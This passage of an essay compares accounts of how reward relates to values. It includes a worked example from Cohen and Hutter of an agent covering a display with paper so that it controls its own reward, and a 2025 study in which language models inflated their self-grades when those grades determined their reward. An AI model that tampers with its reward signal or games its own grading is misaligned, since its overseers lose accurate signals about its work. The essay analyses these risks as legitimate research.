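She needs those two numbers before she can learn anything from the feeling, and she can't get them from the feeling itself. A woman brought up to regard pleasure as temptation might assign a glow a probability of 0.4 if the tape rewards helping and 0.8 if it rewards admiration. After the same gift and the same feeling, her probability that it rewards helping would fall to 1/3. Armstrong and Mindermann found that an observer who infers a person's reward from behaviour needs an assumption about how the person plans. Likewise, people who infer their values from their own rewards need an assumption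 about how the two are related. The evidence account explains how people can revise particular beliefs about their values, but the rule for revising them must come from elsewhere, such as innate tendencies or upbringing.

The two accounts also differ about what would make Alice wrong. If her values are only the best summary of her rewards, they can include only what those rewards reflect. Her rewards respond to what she believes, so "strangers survive" and "I believe that strangers survive" may summarize them equally well. A tape can distinguish the two, since the environment can write 10 when the stranger lives and 0 when Alice wrongly believes that the stranger lives. On the evidence account, Alice's gift is about the stranger only if something besides the fit to her rewards favours the first description. Simplicity might, because the first description doesn't mention her beliefs.

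### When a planner aims at the signal

It is hard to tell from a signal alone what the signal is about, and *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) uses this difficulty to argue against relying on reward to teach a capable planner. The paper considers an idealized agent whose observations inform it about its goal. If its designers send it a large reward to indicate that something in the world is good, the agent may conclude that the good thing was the sending of the reward. No observation can refute this conclusion, because every time the agent received a reward, somebody had also sent one.

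Cohen and Hutter illustrate the argument with a magic box in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*. The box displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. An agent sees the number through a camera and receives it as a reward. So far its rewards have matched both the number on the box and the number in the camera's view. It can test which one determines its reward by putting a piece of paper in front of the box.

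Suppose the box usually shows 0.7 and the agent gives a probability of only 0.1 to the hypothesis that the camera's view matters. The agent can test this hypothesis by writing 1 on the paper, but neglecting its work for that step lowers the number on the box to 0.5. If the box matters, the agent loses 0.2, for an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. If the camera's view matters, the agent can gain 0.3 on each of its next 1,000 steps, for an expected gain of 0.1 × 300 = 30. So it runs the test, receives a reward of 1, and from then on tries to control what the camera sees.

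The agent in this example aims at reward from the start, and Turner denies that training generally produces such agents. Cohen responds with the example of an agent that must master a series of unfamiliar video games, with 50 attempts at each. At first it doesn't know what counts as success in a game, so to do well it must form hypotheses about what produces reward, test them and act on the best one. In Cohen's view, an agent that does this is deliberately optimizing reward, whatever its deeper reasons.

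That is persuasive for the games, but it doesn't follow that the agent will pursue reward outside them. Its deeper reasons for playing matter when it can get the reward without playing. A person who loves games studies how to score points but may have no interest in a device that displays a high score. Likewise, a monk can correctly predict that a narcotic would be more rewarding than meditation and refuse it because it would change his goals. Cohen agrees that people mostly don't maximize the signals in their brains, and attributes this to innate goals that they don't learn from reward. His argument is therefore a warning about agents that learn their goals only from reward, which may not include people.

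The argument bears more directly on the evidence account. Alice's rewards so far fit both the hypothesis that she values her friends, with reward as evidence of this, and the hypothesis that she values reward itself. If she takes a drug and gets a strong reward without any friends, the result doesn't decide between them, because the drug is tampering under the first hypothesis and gives her what she values under the second. Wentworth and Lorell say that reward is clearly not the same as a person's values. A comment on Lorell's page suggests the weaker claim that people intuitively don't value reward for its own sake, which is easier to defend because hedonists have thought hard about the question and would dispute the stronger claim.

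Experiments with language models show that reward can train a system to exploit its own grading. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, the 2025 paper cited earlier for its definition of wireheading, tested models that graded their own answers. When the grades determined their rewards, the models gave themselves much higher grades without becoming correspondingly more accurate. When the grades did not affect their rewards, the models did not inflate them. A model that pursued high grades would behave this way, but so would one in which reward had only strengthened a habit of generous grading. We could distinguish the two by applying Turner's definition and testing whether a model gives up success at its task for reward in situations unlike its training. Even a clear result would be weak evidence about people. Language models learn from human writing before they receive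 any rewards, so they may already have ideas about graders when the rewards begin, a case Turner says he has not analysed. Children receive rewards for years before they have any idea of a reward signal, and by then they already care about other things.

### What each account predicts

We can compare the accounts on three cases. In the first, somebody offers Alice a highly rewarding, addictive drug that she has never tried but whose effects she knows. In the second, she discovers that a charity has been forging the happy letters that made her feel good about giving. In the third, she can save a stranger but will never hear what happened. The table adds a planner that aims at its own future reward and a hidden tape that rewards only the survival of strangers. The other predictions assume that Alice has learned to care about people, not only letters.

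| Account | An untried drug | Forged letters | A stranger she never hears about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shard theory | She refuses if the influences active at the time favour friends or work; taking it would strengthen the habit | The habit of giving remains, but her concern for people pulls her towards another charity | She gives if her tendency to help has spread to strangers |
| Learned value function | She refuses if the plan has a low valence; a first dose could reverse this | The thought of being fooled has a low valence, so she stops giving to the charity | She gives because the thought of a living stranger has a high valence now |
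| Reward as evidence | She expects a rush, but doesn't take it as evidence that the drug is good | She discounts the good feeling and reconsiders what it had seemed to show | She gives if her best estimate of her values includes strangers |
| Planner that aims at future reward | It takes the drug if the lifetime total is higher | It wants the letters to continue if they are still rewarding | It gives only if giving is rewarding in itself |
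| Hidden tape | The drug counts for nothing, except as it affects her ability to save strangers | The letters never counted, so she looks for a charity that saves lives | She gives if the chance of saving the stranger is worth the cost |
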